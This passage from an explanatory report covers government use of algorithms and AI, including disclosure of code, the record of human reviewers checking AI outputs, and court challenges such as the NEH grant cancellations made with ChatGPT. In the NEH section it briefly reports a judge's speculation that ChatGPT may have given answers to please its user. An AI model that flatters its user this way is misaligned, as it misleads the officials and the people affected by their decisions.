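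A request can also fail because of cost. In a 2026 case about the algorithm that decided when people received notices to move from older benefits to Universal Credit, the tribunal found that DWP held more information than it had acknowledged. Solicitors Journal's *Lotz v Information Commissioner* reports that the claimant won the appeal on that point, but that finding the information would cost more than the legal limit. An agency with badly organised records may therefore have to disclose less. First-tier rulings do not bind later tribunals, as the law firm Linklaters notes, so the next requester has to argue much of this again.

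Spain's Supreme Court went further in September 2025 and ordered the government to give Civio, a transparency group, access to the source code of BOSCO. This government program checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills, and Civio had found that it was wrongly rejecting some eligible applicants. The government had refused Civio's request for the code, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts had agreed. The Supreme Court held that neither objection outweighed the public's interest in checking a program that helps decide people's social rights.

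The code of a tool like BOSCO contains the rules, so a programmer and a lawyer can compare it with the statute line by line. The source code of a machine-learning tool reveals much less, because what the tool has learned is stored in its parameters. An outsider would need the parameters or the chance to run test cases. A court could apply the Spanish reasoning to the parameters too, but the privacy and fraud arguments against disclosure would be stronger.

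### Whether disclosure helps fraudsters

Agencies often argue that people who know how a fraud tool works can avoid it. DWP used this argument again in 2026 when it began testing a machine-learning model that picks Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that officials will make every decision on the selected claims and that DWP wants to keep some of the model's criteria confidential.

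The argument has some force. If a model checks only claims with rent above £900 a month, a fraudster who learns this will claim £890. In the Hurfurt case, the First-tier Tribunal made a similar point, that thieves prefer places without cameras. It gave that reasoning more weight than DWP's examples of two gangs convicted of benefit fraud. Nothing suggested that either gang had used knowledge of how the department processed data. One had falsely claimed £53.9 million by submitting fake documents repeatedly until a claim succeeded.

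That gang's method shows that organised criminals can learn which claims get through without reading an impact assessment, so secrecy protects less than DWP implies. But the method supports DWP's case too, because criminals would learn faster, and with fewer failed claims, if DWP published the criteria. The tribunal also heard evidence in private that outsiders cannot assess.

The argument is much weaker for information that does not help anyone design a false claim. DWP has already confirmed that the trial exists, what it is for and that staff check the results. It could also publish how often the model is right. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. Out of 1,000 reviews, 790 would be intrusive checks of correct claims. If the model raised the figure to 35%, 140 fewer people with correct claims would be checked. Publishing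 the percentages with and without the model would show whether it works without showing fraudsters how to avoid it.

Whether to publish results for different groups is harder to decide. The Lab says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. In Hurfurt's case, the tribunal noted that DWP does not process data with reference to protected characteristics such as age or disability. This is little reassurance, because a model that does not use age can still flag older people disproportionately through something that varies with age, such as how long they have claimed. Only the results can show whether that happens. A gang with stolen identities might use published results to learn which ages are checked less often, but DWP could reduce that risk by using broad age bands and publishing after it has updated the model.

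DWP could also tell people after a review that a model selected their claim. A gang with hundreds of claims could compare which ones the model picked and guess at the criteria, though it can already see which claims DWP reviews. An honest claimant whom the model has selected three times would have a reason to complain about the model as well as the latest review.

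## Human reviewers inside the agency

A notice or an explanation helps people only after the agency has decided, whereas a human reviewer inside the agency is supposed to catch mistakes before the decision is sent out. American, Canadian and European rules all rely on these reviewers for riskier tools. Studies of how well people do this job have found effects ranging from real benefit to harm.

### What a reviewer needs

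An official has to open the woman's medical file to notice the diagnosis that the language model left out of her summary, and that takes time. The official must also know enough about the tool to suspect a gap, and enough about disability benefits to see that the diagnosis matters. The official then needs the authority to replace the result, and a manager who won't treat the extra half hour as poor performance.

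The EU's AI Act will require some of this for high-risk systems from December 2027. The provider must meet the design requirements in Article 14, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and the agency must follow the staffing rules in Article 26.

| What the reviewer needs | Article 14 (provider) | Article 26 (agency) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No rule | Must give reviewers "the necessary support", which could include time |
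| The underlying evidence | Must enable reviewers to interpret the output and spot anomalies, but need not show them the case file | No explicit rule |
| Training | Must enable reviewers to understand the system's abilities and limits | Must choose people with the necessary competence and training |
| Authority to override | Must enable reviewers to disregard, override or reverse the output | Must choose people with the necessary authority |
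| No penalty for overriding | No rule | No rule |

Article 14 also requires the provider to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output too readily. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, although reviewers probably have others. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws neglect the quality of human oversight. An agency could meet many of the requirements in the table and still give each official only two minutes per case.

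### When review adds errors

A reviewer can correct a wrong output, but can also change a right one. Suppose a tool gets a share *e* of cases wrong. Reviewers catch and correct a share *c* of those errors, and wrongly change a share *w* of the outputs that were right. The error rate after review is:

> final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The wrong decisions that remain after human review include the tool's errors that reviewers miss and the errors that reviewers add. Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time, and reviewers catch 30% of its errors but wrongly change 5% of its correct outputs. Out of 1,000 cases, the tool gets 100 wrong. The reviewers correct 30 of these, which leaves 70, but they also wrongly change 45 of the 900 correct outputs. The agency ends up with 115 wrong decisions, or 11.5%, which is 15 more than it would have made without the review.

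Review reduces errors only if the reviewers correct more cases than they spoil, so *ec* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, or equivalently, *c*/*w* must be greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. This condition is harder to meet as the tool gets better, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. The last column below assumes the same reviewers throughout, with *c* at 30% and *w* at 5%.

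| Tool's error rate | Review helps if *c* is more than | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 times *w* | 6.3% |
| 5% | 19 times *w* | 8.3% |
| 10% | 9 times *w* | 11.5% |
| 23% | 3.3 times *w* | 20.0% |
| 40% | 1.5 times *w* | 31.0% |

The 23% row is close to a measured error rate. Vals AI tests language models on 459 questions about SNAP, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. The best model on its leaderboard, Claude Opus 5, answered 76.93% correctly. When a tool is wrong that often, even the mediocre reviewers in the example are worth having.

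The formula counts every mistake equally, but an agency may consider some mistakes worse than others. If the 30 corrected cases involve people who would have lost their income, and the 45 spoiled ones involve small overpayments, 11.5% may be the better result. An agency can account for this by calculating the rates separately for refusals and approvals.

### Experiments with risk scores

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An official may follow wrong advice, for example by refusing a claim that scored 87 for fraud although the invoices are in order. Or they may overlook a problem, such as the missing diagnosis, because the computer did not flag it. People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which is known as algorithm aversion. In the formula, automation bias lowers *c* and algorithm aversion raises *w*.

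Small inconveniences can make automation bias worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. An agency should expect officials to correct fewer errors if they must fill in a form to override a suggestion but can accept it with one click.

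*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes the best-known case against relying on reviewers. It surveys 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed the official's discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Most of the research Green reviewed suggested that people could not reliably do what these policies expected of them.

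Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but mostly to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended for release. Explaining a tool's output did not solve the problem, and in some studies it made people trust wrong recommendations more.

In other experiments, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's, so the experiments showed no automation bias. But participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Reviewers who are selective in this way might override a tool at a normal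 rate overall while accepting its errors about one group.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment on discrimination that the EU's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023. The researchers had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game that measured whether they repaid money. They then asked 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking to choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people, and paid the professionals according to how well one of the people they chose had done.

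Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, since the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove the nationality bias. The warning's small effect casts doubt on the approach in Article 14, which relies on reviewers being aware of a problem.

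The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. In interviews, some said they needed better guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

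The best evidence that review can work comes from child protection. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that scores reports of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, and call workers decide which families to investigate. A software fault made the tool show wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined 11,802 referrals to see whether the workers had noticed.

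To some extent, call workers had identified reports whose displayed scores were too low. Among reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those with a higher true score for investigation, but only around 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15% of those they visited in the second, which suggests that the call workers had spotted real problems.

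Workers did less well with scores that were too high. The highest scores triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which a worker could cancel only with a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66% of all the families with this label. Among families who had it only because of the fault, they investigated 57% and cancelled the label for the other 43%.

Putting these percentages straight into the formula would be wrong. Even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction, and a worker who overrides it because of what the caller said may well be right. To measure *c* and *w*, an agency has to know what the right decision was. In child protection, that may take months to become clear, if it ever does.

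Two randomised trials come closer to this by following what happened to the children. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) ran one in another US county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers there meet each morning to decide which families to visit. For a random selection of families, the team could look up a risk score. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

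The teams did not simply visit the families with the highest scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could think about what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool also did better than the tool would have alone. This evidence is weaker than the hospital figures, because legal and practical constraints meant the study could not include a group in which the tool decided by itself. Differences in harm between groups of children roughly halved, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance.

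*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a similar trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a score alongside the usual records provided more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

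### Experiments with language models

A chatbot gives the reviewer a ready answer instead of a score. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of chatbot answers on 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. They help people apply for SNAP and other benefits but do not decide the claims.

Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, and the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers prepared a right and a wrong suggestion for every question, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels between 53% and 100%.

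| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The chatbots clearly helped the caseworkers, but caseworkers with the better chatbots gave less accurate answers than the chatbots did. Those with the best chatbots would have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% correctly. They had no chatbot errors to catch, so all their mistakes count as *w*, which was 35%.

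Caseworkers also trusted the chatbot when it was wrong. On the easiest questions, which they usually answered correctly on their own, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. The same caseworkers showed both automation bias and algorithm aversion because they could not tell good suggestions from bad ones.

The test was harder than ordinary work because the researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up. But the accuracy levels were realistic, since the chatbot that inspired the study answered 85% of the test questions correctly. The caseworkers' results began to lag behind the chatbot's at around 80% accuracy. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week real-world pilot in which caseworkers tended to use that chatbot less over time.

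For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues worked with the officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official sends them further questions. The researchers trained a language model to suggest topics and draft the questions, which the official could edit, delete or add to.

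A randomised trial on real past claims compared questions written by the model alone, by officials using the model, and by officials without it. The state's quality assurance staff judged the questions. Officials who used the model liked it, and their questions were much better than those in the historical files. But officials without it did just as well and took no longer.

If the researchers had compared the new questions only with the old files, they would have credited the model with an improvement it did not cause. Perhaps officials took more care because they were in a trial. The model may have reduced the differences between officials, which would matter to claimants whose result now depends partly on which official gets their file.

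### Why the results differ

How much a reviewer can add depends largely on whether they have information that the tool lacks. Call workers in Allegheny County had the caller's account and could open the county's records, which still held the correct data when the score was wrong. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the AI used only facts that the professionals could also see, so they had little to add except their own preferences.

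Experience matters too. The Allegheny workers had made these decisions before the tool arrived and knew how to read the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not know whether people hired later, who have always worked with a score, would do as well. An agency's reviewers may therefore get worse as experienced staff retire, even if the tool stays the same.

The studies also make different comparisons. In Los Angeles, staff with the tool did better than staff without it, but worse than the best chatbots would have done alone. A vendor can truthfully advertise the first result, but the second is the one that matters if the agency has promised that its staff will catch the tool's errors. The child protection trials suggest that staff using a tool can do better than either the staff or the tool alone, at least when the tool summarises a family's history and the staff concentrate on its current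 situation.

None of this shows how well an official would check a summary of a medical file. The child protection tools produced a single number. An official has some reason to doubt a low number if the caller sounds frightened, but has no similar reason to doubt a fluent summary.

### Should agencies have to prove that review works?

Green proposes that before an agency uses a tool for high-stakes decisions, it should have to justify the tool in writing. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, might be forbidden outright. For others, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. If it wanted staff to work with the tool, it would have to show that they can oversee it and that they make better decisions with it.

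The evidence would come from experiments, first with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit, and then with the officials who would use the tool. The agency would publish its case, which an elected or otherwise accountable body would have to approve. Green models this step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. After approval, the agency would have to keep monitoring its reviewers.

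None of the policies in Green's survey required such a test. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine called for the AI Act to include one, after an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations over several rounds, even when told how the algorithm worked. The final Act requires providers to design for oversight and agencies to staff it, but neither has to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

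Green's strongest point is that the promise of a human check can make a bad tool look acceptable, and also makes it easier to blame the official when something goes wrong. Testing the check before launch would expose a worthless one while the agency could still refuse to buy the tool. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly treats the design stage as one of the points where human judgement belongs.

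The proposal would be hard for a small council, which cannot easily run two experiments and a public approval process for every tool. Experiments can also mislead, as the careful control group in Colorado shows. And Green wrote before the two child protection trials, which make it harder to assume that review usually fails. A reasonable compromise would be to require tests only where a wrong decision could do serious harm, and to let agencies share results for the same tool and a similar task.

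Some governments have concluded instead that officials should have less discretion. Australia did so in aged care, where assessors have been unable to override the classification tool since November 2025. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told senators that under the old system people with similar needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors put about 20–25% of home care packages in the highest category nationally, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions.

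A fixed rule would reduce that injustice, but a tool can be consistently wrong, as Robodebt was when it applied the same averaging to everyone. Removing the override sets both *c* and *w* to zero in the formula, so the agency's error rate becomes the same as the tool's. This is an improvement only if the reviewers were introducing more errors than they corrected. The department could not tell the senators how often assessors had challenged the tool's result. Of 181 completed internal reviews, 24 had changed the decision, though people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case.

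The Colorado trial suggests another way to make decisions more consistent, since the officials there could change anything the model wrote.

### How to test and improve review

The easiest measure is to record how often officials override the tool. A rate near zero is a warning sign, and so is a large difference in rates between offices or between ethnic groups. But the rate does not show whether the overrides are right.

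The reviewers in the first example make 75 changes in 1,000 cases, of which 30 correct errors and 45 introduce them, leaving 115 errors. A second team could make 75 changes that all correct errors, leaving 25. Both teams have an override rate of 7.5%. If the agency sets that rate as a target to show that its reviewers are independent, they can meet it by changing decisions at random.

Planting test cases is the most direct way to tell the two teams apart. The agency takes closed cases, has two experts agree on the right answer to each, and returns some to the queue with a wrong output attached. Gosciak and colleagues prepared their chatbot's suggestions in much the same way. The agency must also plant correct outputs, because an official who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It must intercept the results before they reach a real person.

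The test needs a fairly large number of cases. If officials catch 15 of 50 planted errors, the agency's best estimate of *c* is 30%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. Wrong changes are rarer, so measuring *w* takes several hundred correct cases. The proportion of errors should also be close to normal. If half the test files contain mistakes, officials will soon become more suspicious than usual, and the results will overstate how well they normally perform.

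Agencies could also have officials record their own decision before they see the tool's output. Green cites studies in which this improved how people used algorithms. The record also shows when the tool changed an official's mind.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this method to compare members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants identified something, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. An agency could use the same records to find officials who switch too easily, although these figures do not show how much making a first judgement protected participants from wrong advice.

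Requiring officials to do the whole job before they see the tool's output removes most of the time saved. With a summary, for example, the official would have to read the full file first. The requirement makes sense for a random sample of cases, or for decisions where getting it right matters more than speed, such as removing a child from their family.

A second reader can help or harm, depending on who has the final say. Suppose two officials each catch 30% of errors and wrongly change 5% of correct outputs, and their mistakes are independent. For a tool with a 10% error rate, the result is:

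| Rule | Errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly changed | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 30% | 5% | 11.5% |
| Two readers, either can change the output | 51% | 9.75% | 13.7% |
| Two readers, both must agree to change it | 9% | 0.25% | 9.3% |

Requiring both reviewers to agree is the only rule in the table that improves on the tool, but the improvement is slight and takes twice the staff time. In practice the gain would be different, because two people with the same training and the same summary will tend to miss the same errors. The AI Act requires at least two people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can remove this duty in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

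A second reader is most useful when working from different evidence. One official could read the summary and another the medical file, without seeing each other's conclusions, and a third could settle the cases where they disagree. The Grimon and Mills trial also offers some support for having reviewers discuss cases, because the tool improved fairness more in larger teams, where one member looked up records while another took notes.

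## Court review of AI-assisted decisions

If nobody inside the agency notices that the language model left out the diagnosis, and the agency sends the refusal, the woman can normally ask a tribunal for merits review. Many decisions carry no right to merits review, however, and a person can challenge those decisions, or the agency's use of the tool, only through judicial review.

A court quashes a decision only on recognised legal grounds, and judges have mostly applied the existing ones to AI tools. Seven matter most.

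| Ground | What the claimant has to show | How it might arise in her case |
|---|---|---|
| No legal authority | The body that decided had no power to do so | The law gives the decision to one agency, and another made it |
| Improper delegation | Someone, or something, other than the person named in the law really decided | The official signs every refusal the model drafts |
| Failure to inquire | The agency did not take reasonable steps to find out what it needed to know | It never tested the model on medical files |
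| Irrelevant factors | The decision relied on something that should not count, or ignored something that had to | The official never considered the missing diagnosis |
| Unfair procedure | She had no proper chance to answer the case against her | She never saw the summary |
| Inadequate reasons | The law required reasons, and those given do not explain the result | The letter says only "insufficient medical evidence" |
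| Discrimination | The decision treated a protected group worse without a lawful justification | The model leaves out more from the files of people with mental illness |

In common-law countries, only the reasoning a court needed for its result can bind later courts. A remark in passing may persuade other judges, but they are free to ignore it. Some of the strongest judicial statements about government software are remarks of this kind.

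### Whether a computer's output is open to review

An agency may argue that software that only retrieves or calculates makes no decision, so a court has nothing to review. The New Zealand government won on this point in the High Court against Allan Yorston. He had asked the Ministry of Justice for a report of his convictions in 2023, and the ministry's software had replaced the date of each conviction with the date of the sentence. The judge held that producing the report was "essentially mechanical" and outside judicial review.

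In February 2026 the Court of Appeal disagreed. Justice Cull (2026), writing for the court in *Yorston v Attorney-General*, said that the ministry runs and oversees the system, and that producing the reports is an exercise of executive power and "must be amenable to review". The court added that the ministry seemed to have "ultimate responsibility" for the system's accuracy.

Yorston still lost, because the ministry had already corrected his records and the court dismissed the appeal as moot. It did not need to settle whether the reports were reviewable, and it left open how closely a court may examine a mechanical process. In *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), the Supreme Court of New Zealand refused a further appeal in July for much the same reason. *Automation under review*, a commentary by the law firm Simpson Grierson, therefore treats the question of reviewability as not finally decided.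 But an agency would be unwise to rely on the old argument after three appeal judges have rejected it. The firm expects future challenges to focus on how agencies design, test and monitor their systems.

### Who had the power to decide

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, had awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. Two men in their twenties made the decision. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit the president had created that year, and had no experience of government or of judging humanities projects.

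The president had ordered agencies to stop funding work connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff had already rated the grants for such links. One of the two men, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant the staff had marked "not applicable". He asked it, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and required a yes or no with a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum's exhibition, an edition of ancient Roman laws and old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra.

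The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that a chatbot had produced these answers. He asked Fox to spare some of the projects, but added that "it's your decision". The two men rejected his recommendation, and DOGE sent out the cancellation notices with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

In May 2026 a federal judge in New York declared the cancellations unlawful in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026). The judge held that Congress had given authority over the grants to the NEH's chair, who must normally hear from an expert council before awarding one. No statute gave DOGE any power over the grants. The claim would have succeeded on this ground even if Fox had read every application and not used ChatGPT. This holding therefore doesn't settle whether an official who does have the power may use a chatbot in this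 way.

Relying on an AI tool can raise the question of whether an official has delegated the decision to it. In the UK, a minister's officials can generally use the minister's powers, because nobody expects the minister to decide every case in person. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) warned that this permission may not extend to software. Taking advice is not delegation unless the adviser in effect dictates the result. In his view, an official can lawfully rely on a tool if they exercise real oversight, consider all the relevant data, and have the authority and competence to change the result.

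An official who rejects every claim that scores above 80 for fraud fails that test. The official probably also breaks the related rule against "fettering" a discretion. An agency may adopt a general policy, but it must be willing to listen to someone who says their case is different. Lord Sales was giving a lecture, not a judgment, so no court has to follow him.

Canadian judges have paid less attention to the tool. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an applicant who had been refused a work permit objected that the immigration department had used Chinook, software that gathers applicants' details into a spreadsheet so that officers can process applications faster. The Federal Court said that a visa officer had made the decision, and that it would stand if it was reasonable, whether or not AI had played a part.

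This works well if the officer's reasons show what the officer considered, but badly if software selected what the officer saw, because a refusal based on a spreadsheet that omits a bank statement can still seem reasonable. An overview of Canadian law on Mondaq suggests that claimants there could also use a department's breach of the federal directive on automated decisions to help show that a decision was unreasonable, although the directive is policy and does not bind the courts. A missing peer review might therefore count against the department.

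### What an agency must find out about its tool

The duty to inquire comes from a 1976 English dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools. The education secretary ordered it to abolish them as planned, because he doubted that it could select pupils in time when teachers were threatening not to help. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him. As Huq explains, Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary had not found out whether the council could select pupils without the teachers' help.

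Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, those reasonable steps should include finding out whether the tool is suitable and reliable. How much the agency must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the tool. An agency that uses a model to sort its post would need to do very little, but one whose officials read a model's summary instead of the medical file would need good evidence that the summaries are complete.

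The agency decides what inquiries to make, which makes challenges difficult for claimants. A court will normally intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought those inquiries sufficient, a standard named after the *Wednesbury* case of 1948. Showing that more testing would have been sensible is not enough.

Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, questions whether the existing standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests closer review where it puts fundamental rights at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate. The more an official depends on a tool, the more a rational decision depends on the tool's reliability, so the agency will have to do more to meet the same standard.

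The two views often lead to the same result. An agency that tested nothing and relied on a vendor's unexplained claim of 90% accuracy should lose under either. The results could differ if the agency had tested the tool on 100 simple medical files, none of which concerned mental illness. A reasonable official might have thought that sufficient, so the agency would probably win under *Wednesbury*. Under closer review, a judge could ask whether 100 simple files were enough for a benefit that people live on.

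Craig's approach would protect more people, but it would require judges to assess the design of a test, which few can do without expert help. Judges can adopt Huq's approach now, without a change in the law. Lord Sales also sees a use for the duty, and would have it cover reasonable checks for bias.

The argument remains largely untested, but the English courts have reached a similar result under a statute that requires public authorities in Britain to consider how their actions affect equality. In *Bridges* (2020), a case about live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused, on grounds of commercial confidentiality, to release the details needed to check. The court found this understandable but held that it did not excuse the police. The claimant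 did not have to prove that the software was biased, which would have been far harder.

### Relevant and irrelevant factors

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with no income. From April 2022, people could apply only online, and the agency automatically checked their bank accounts and government databases. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, explains that any deposit in an applicant's account counted as a sign of income. A loan from a cousin or money held for a neighbour could therefore count as income.

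The number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022, less than a third of the 18.3 million people the government thought the grant was for. Appeals were also online only. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal listed the case for hearing on 25 August 2026.

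As with Robodebt's averaging, the fault here was in the rule. An official who treated every deposit as income when working by hand would have made the same mistakes. Gaffley therefore does not read the ruling as making automated decisions unlawful in themselves. Because the rule was written into regulations, the claimants could also challenge it without knowing anything about the code.

Factors inside a machine-learning tool are harder to find. Lord Sales suggests that judges check whether officials considered:

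- whether each input has a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision
- how accurate the tool is in live use
- how much weight factors outside the tool deserve
- how uncertain the link is between the inputs and the prediction.

For the woman whose claim scored 87 for fraud, this could mean asking why the program counted the length of her claim and whether long claims are more often dishonest. An official who has only the score cannot answer these questions.

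### Fair procedure and reasons

Two cases from 2026 involved case law invented by AI, which is a different problem from those raised by tools that score or summarise claims. In Tasmania, Susan Neill-Fraser had served 13 years in prison for murdering her partner and has always said she is innocent. In December 2024 the parole board barred her from saying this to the media, "directly or indirectly". The board's secretary used AI to prepare a document defending the ban, and her lawyers noticed that it cited court rulings that did not exist.

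The Russian-language broadcaster RTVI, citing ABC News, reports that the Supreme Court of Tasmania held the condition invalid because the procedure was unfair, the condition was legally unreasonable and its wording was uncertain. (According to Pulse Tasmania's headline, *Parole board lifts media gag order on Susan Neill-Fraser, law centre says*, the board ended the ban.) The invented rulings are not among the reported grounds. Neill-Fraser's lawyers had begun the case in April 2025 with arguments about reasonableness and free political communication, which did not depend on AI.

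The English case, *Tobosaru*, concerned the extradition of two Romanians. The Crown Prosecution Service cited authorities that did not exist and accepted that generative AI was their likely source, but blamed the lawyer who had failed to check them. *AI Reliance, CPS practice and public law risk* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, takes the case as a warning that unchecked AI material can make a decision unfair or irrational. The warning is sound, but the High Court upheld both extraditions, showing that a fictitious citation does not make a decision unlawful if real law and evidence support it.

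In both cases the mistake was also unusually easy to catch, because any lawyer can look up a citation.

Reasons should help with this. English law imposes no general duty to give them, though a statute may require them and courts require them where fairness does. The NEH gave its grantees limited reasons. One version of the notice said that the grant no longer served "the agency's needs and priorities" and mentioned the president's agenda. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, so a museum could not have learned from it that a chatbot had misread its exhibition.

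Courts usually distrust reasons that an agency produces after someone has sued, because even an honest official may adjust them to fit the challenge. Lord Sales thinks judges should be somewhat more willing to accept later reasons for automated decisions, since requiring a full explanation each time could slow the system down. He thinks judges should still look carefully at any explanation the responsible official cannot give personally.

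That caution matters most for language models, whose later explanations can be untrue. A log made at the time is much better evidence.

### Discrimination

McMahon's other two grounds were that the cancellations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. NEH grants pay for what scholars and artists want to say, not for the government's own message, so officials could not withdraw them because they disliked a viewpoint. ChatGPT had labelled a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust as DEI because it amplified "marginalized voices", and Fox testified that he agreed.

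The government argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. The judge rejected this and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not point to one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT and left the grant in place. This was part of the court's reasoning on free speech, although a district court's ruling does not bind other judges. The judge also suggested that ChatGPT may have supplied reasons to please its user, but this was speculation.

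Few claimants will have evidence this good, because few agencies write an unlawful criterion into a prompt. If a risk score flags disabled people too often, a single refusal will not reveal it. Lord Sales points out that bias in an opaque system may be very hard to detect until it has made a substantial number of decisions and someone can look for patterns. A claimant normally has only the decision in their own case, while the agency holds them all.

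### Getting the evidence

The NEH case also shows how much court review depends on the administrative record, the documents a US court uses to assess what an agency did. The government first produced 27 documents and presented them as the complete record. All came from the NEH, and none mentioned ChatGPT, the keyword searches or how the grants were chosen. Before the claimants had obtained any evidence from the other side, the judge had thought they were unlikely to prove that DOGE acted without authority.

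In December 2025 the judge ordered the government to complete the record. The government produced about 3,700 more documents, and the claimants then succeeded on a claim it had seemed likely to defeat. They were fortunate that Fox had saved ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet. A caseworker who types a question into a chatbot and copies the answer into a letter may leave no record of using it. If the file does not identify the model's version, an expert cannot reliably repeat the test, because a newer version may answer differently.

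English claimants are in a weaker position. Courts seldom order disclosure in judicial review. They rely instead on the agency's duty of candour, which requires it to explain the relevant facts fully even if they harm its case. Witnesses rarely give evidence in person. A claimant must also file the claim promptly, and no later than three months after the grounds arise, unless the court extends the time. Someone who learns about a tool through a freedom of information request may be years too late.

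Lord Sales proposes several changes, most of which judges could make without new legislation.

| Difficulty | Proposal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant needs to know how the tool works before the court will let the case proceed | The duty of candour begins before the claim does | It helps only people who already suspect that a tool was used |
| Three months is too short to investigate an opaque system | Courts extend the deadline more readily | The agency waits longer to learn whether its decisions are safe |
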